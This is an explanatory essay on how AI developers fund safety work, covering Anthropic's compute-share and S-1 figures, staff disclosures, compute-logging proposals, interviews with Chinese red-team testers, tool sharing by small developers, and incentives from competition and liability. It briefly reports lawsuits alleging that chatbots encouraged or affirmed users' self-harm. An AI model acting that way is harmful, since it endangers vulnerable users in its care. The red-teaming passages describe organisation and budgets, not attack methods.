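Anthropic has published one of the few figures for safety's share of computing power. In September 2026 it estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research carried out by AI used about 12 per cent. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give outside evaluators access to such figures.

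The 6 per cent figure covers one week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. It is also a share of research computing, so it presumably leaves out the classifiers that screen customers' requests.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, provides more figures. As Gan reports, the company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its computing costs in the first half of the year. If research took 60 per cent, as one estimate for 2025 suggests, then 6 per cent of research spending would be about $200 million a quarter. This estimate is very rough because it applies one week's share to a different period and assumes that shares of computing time and cost are the same.

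At least 73 per cent of Anthropic's computing costs therefore went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety work there should come from slowing capability research. This is plausible but uncertain, because the 73 per cent also includes free users and internal use, so research alone could fall below the model's 64 per cent threshold.

Even less information is available about staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies how many full-time technical staff their safety research teams had. Five companies answered the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no headcounts. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, which may affect its grades, but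 the missing numbers are evident in the companies' own answers.

OpenAI did give the institute some spending figures. It has budgeted $2 million for grants for independent research on AI and mental health, which attracted more than 1,000 applications. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation has promised an initial $25 billion for curing disease and for "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. It aims to invest at least $1 billion of this in the 12 months from March 2026. The foundation has not said how much will go to AI resilience, and none of these figures show what the company spends on testing its own products.

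Some researchers have tried to estimate priorities from outside the companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of companies' research publications into safety, capabilities and other work. A title doesn't show whether the work took one person a week or fifty people a year, and companies differ in what they publish, so the counts are a weak basis for comparing budgets.

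A better approach would be for each company to log its computing work in a database, recording the hours of chip time and the purpose, and then publish the totals, as Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They think a basic version would be too easy to game, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That might be accurate enough to distinguish between their two examples, in which capability research takes 20 and 66 per cent of the total. But the error could still be as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported.

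Classifying the work would also cause arguments. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say the boundary of capability research is too fuzzy to define perfectly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies relabel capability research as something else. That makes sense for a limit on capability research, but a developer comparing its own safeguards needs finer categories, because "safety" can include both a study of how models reason and a filter for abusive photographs.

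None of these disclosures shows how much a company spends on red-teaming, watermarking or preventing abusive images, so outsiders can't tell whether the next dollar would do more good in one area than another. Developers could publish broad spending ranges for each without telling attackers anything useful.

### How organisations resource red teams

Interviews with testers give some idea of what happens inside organisations. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who carried out, managed or studied red-teaming or closely related work. The interviewees included staff at technology companies, university researchers and employees of firms that test other companies' systems.

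Of the 13 participants who gave a team size, ten said their team had ten or fewer people, although the largest had 50. More than half of all participants had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. Twelve worked mainly on text and eight tested images, but only two tested video and two tested audio. If this pattern is common, cloned voices and faked videos get much less attention than chatbots, regardless of where they would fall in a formal ranking of risks.

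Several participants were engineers who did red-teaming alongside their main job, and some both looked for weaknesses and proposed fixes. Combining the roles can save time in a small team, but people then have to judge their own fixes. At a large social media platform, four people each monitored a different list of keywords for a tool that writes comments. One of them said their discussions were limited to the assigned words and had no broader goal. Such a team can work through its lists efficiently without ever asking whether they cover the worst risks.

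The interviews also show how managers can undermine testing they have paid for. One outsourced tester described making a system generate false reports of a weather disaster. The managers first thought the reports might help promote the product, but later angrily ordered the testers to stop. The tester believed they did this because they wanted the defending team to win. Money spent on testing in those conditions has a low return, even when the testers are skilled.

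Red-teaming often began just before release, after the design was settled, and few testers used research on actual users. Participants gave vague and differing answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. One company recruited especially disruptive users to join its tests, which should produce more varied attacks but won't necessarily reveal what happens to vulnerable people.

Automation had not solved the staffing problem either. Eleven of the 15 participants whom Ren and colleagues count as red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available. Tools have improved since, so this finding may be out of date.

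The researchers recruited participants, all working in one country, through social networks and personal referrals. The study is therefore good evidence that these problems exist, but it can't show how common they are or how Western frontier developers divide their budgets. It also doesn't measure whether better-funded teams prevented more harm. Still, the participants' accounts suggest that organisations often fund the testing they already know how to do, without comparing the returns across risks.

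### What small developers can share or buy

Fixed costs are hardest for small developers to cover. Suppose an abuse classifier costs $3 million to build and $30,000 a year to run on a small image service. A company with a safety budget of $500,000 can't afford to build the classifier but can easily afford to run one built by another company.

Much of this material is free or cheap. OpenAI's classifier for child abuse imagery is free to vetted organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation offers hash matching to eligible start-ups, and Google's text watermark is open-source. A small developer can also build on a large developer's hosted model and benefit from its existing safeguards.

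Small companies can share information as well as tools. Ten makers of photo editors could pool the harmless prompts that their classifiers wrongly block and the harmful ones that they miss. They would need to agree on who may see the dangerous examples, but each would get far more test cases than it could write alone. They might also share the cost of an expert that none could employ full-time, such as a child-protection specialist.

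When many products use the same classifier, a trick that defeats it will work on all of them. A small developer should therefore add at least one safeguard suited to its own product. For a photo editor, that could be a plain ban on sexualised edits of real people.

Outside firms can supply testers for a few weeks before a launch, but a developer that spends its whole safety budget on testing will have nothing left to fix the problems they find. A company with only one safety engineer is usually better off with a modest test followed by two weeks of fixes than with a thorough test alone.

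### How competition and liability change the budget

The allocation model includes every loss, whoever suffers it, but a company deciding what to spend may count only the part it expects to pay for itself. For a risk with a yearly loss of $40 million and a response rate of 0.5, a developer that bore the full loss would spend about $6 million, the point at which the next dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm. That would reduce the total yearly loss to $2 million. If the developer bore a tenth of the loss, it would spend about $1.4 million, and the total would fall only to $20 million. If it bore a twentieth or less, it would spend nothing.

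Competition can widen the gap. Safety staff and computing power could instead be used to release the next product sooner, and a delay may send customers to a rival. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own, and that some cite their competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since supported the idea of a pause, but only if other major developers stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

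In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's filing similarly. On this reading, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but wants other restraints to apply to the whole industry. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety. A document written for investors may understate this, and Gan notes that the same filing describes releases Anthropic delayed or limited so that safety measures could keep up.

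Rules that apply to every developer can remove part of the disadvantage. OpenAI had less reason to fear losing customers over text watermarks once EU law required everyone to mark generated content. But such rules help only with the measures they cover. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House on monitoring their models and having independent auditors assess their controls. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of computing power for safety research, so a signatory could comply and still underfund that research.

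Liability makes the company pay for more of the harm. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now tests models for mental-health risks as part of its standard pre-launch checks, using simulated conversations that adapt to the model's replies. A company facing such claims has a much stronger reason to pay for long-conversation tests than one worried only about a bad score, though the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused OpenAI's change.

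Developers have the strongest legal incentive to prevent a harm when the victim can show which product caused it. A person depicted in a fake picture may be able to prove that a particular app produced it, especially if the app posted it publicly or left a watermark. A bank customer who loses $500 to a fraudulent email will rarely know which model wrote it, and the sum is too small to justify a lawsuit. If developers respond mainly to the threat of being sued, they will spend too little on preventing fraud, even when it causes larger total losses.

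Liability is also weak against catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, which would cover only about an eighth of a $1 trillion loss. A start-up could pay almost none of it. Mandatory testing before release is a better remedy for those risks, since it doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards.

Lawsuits could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a red-team report is evidence that the developer knew about a weakness. If courts punished every recorded failure, companies would benefit from testing as little as possible. Courts and regulators should instead treat serious testing and prompt repairs as evidence of care, and failure to run an obvious test as evidence against the company. The developer of an image editor would then face greater legal risk if it had never tested whether the tool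 would undress someone than if its records showed that the tool once did so and engineers fixed it before launch.
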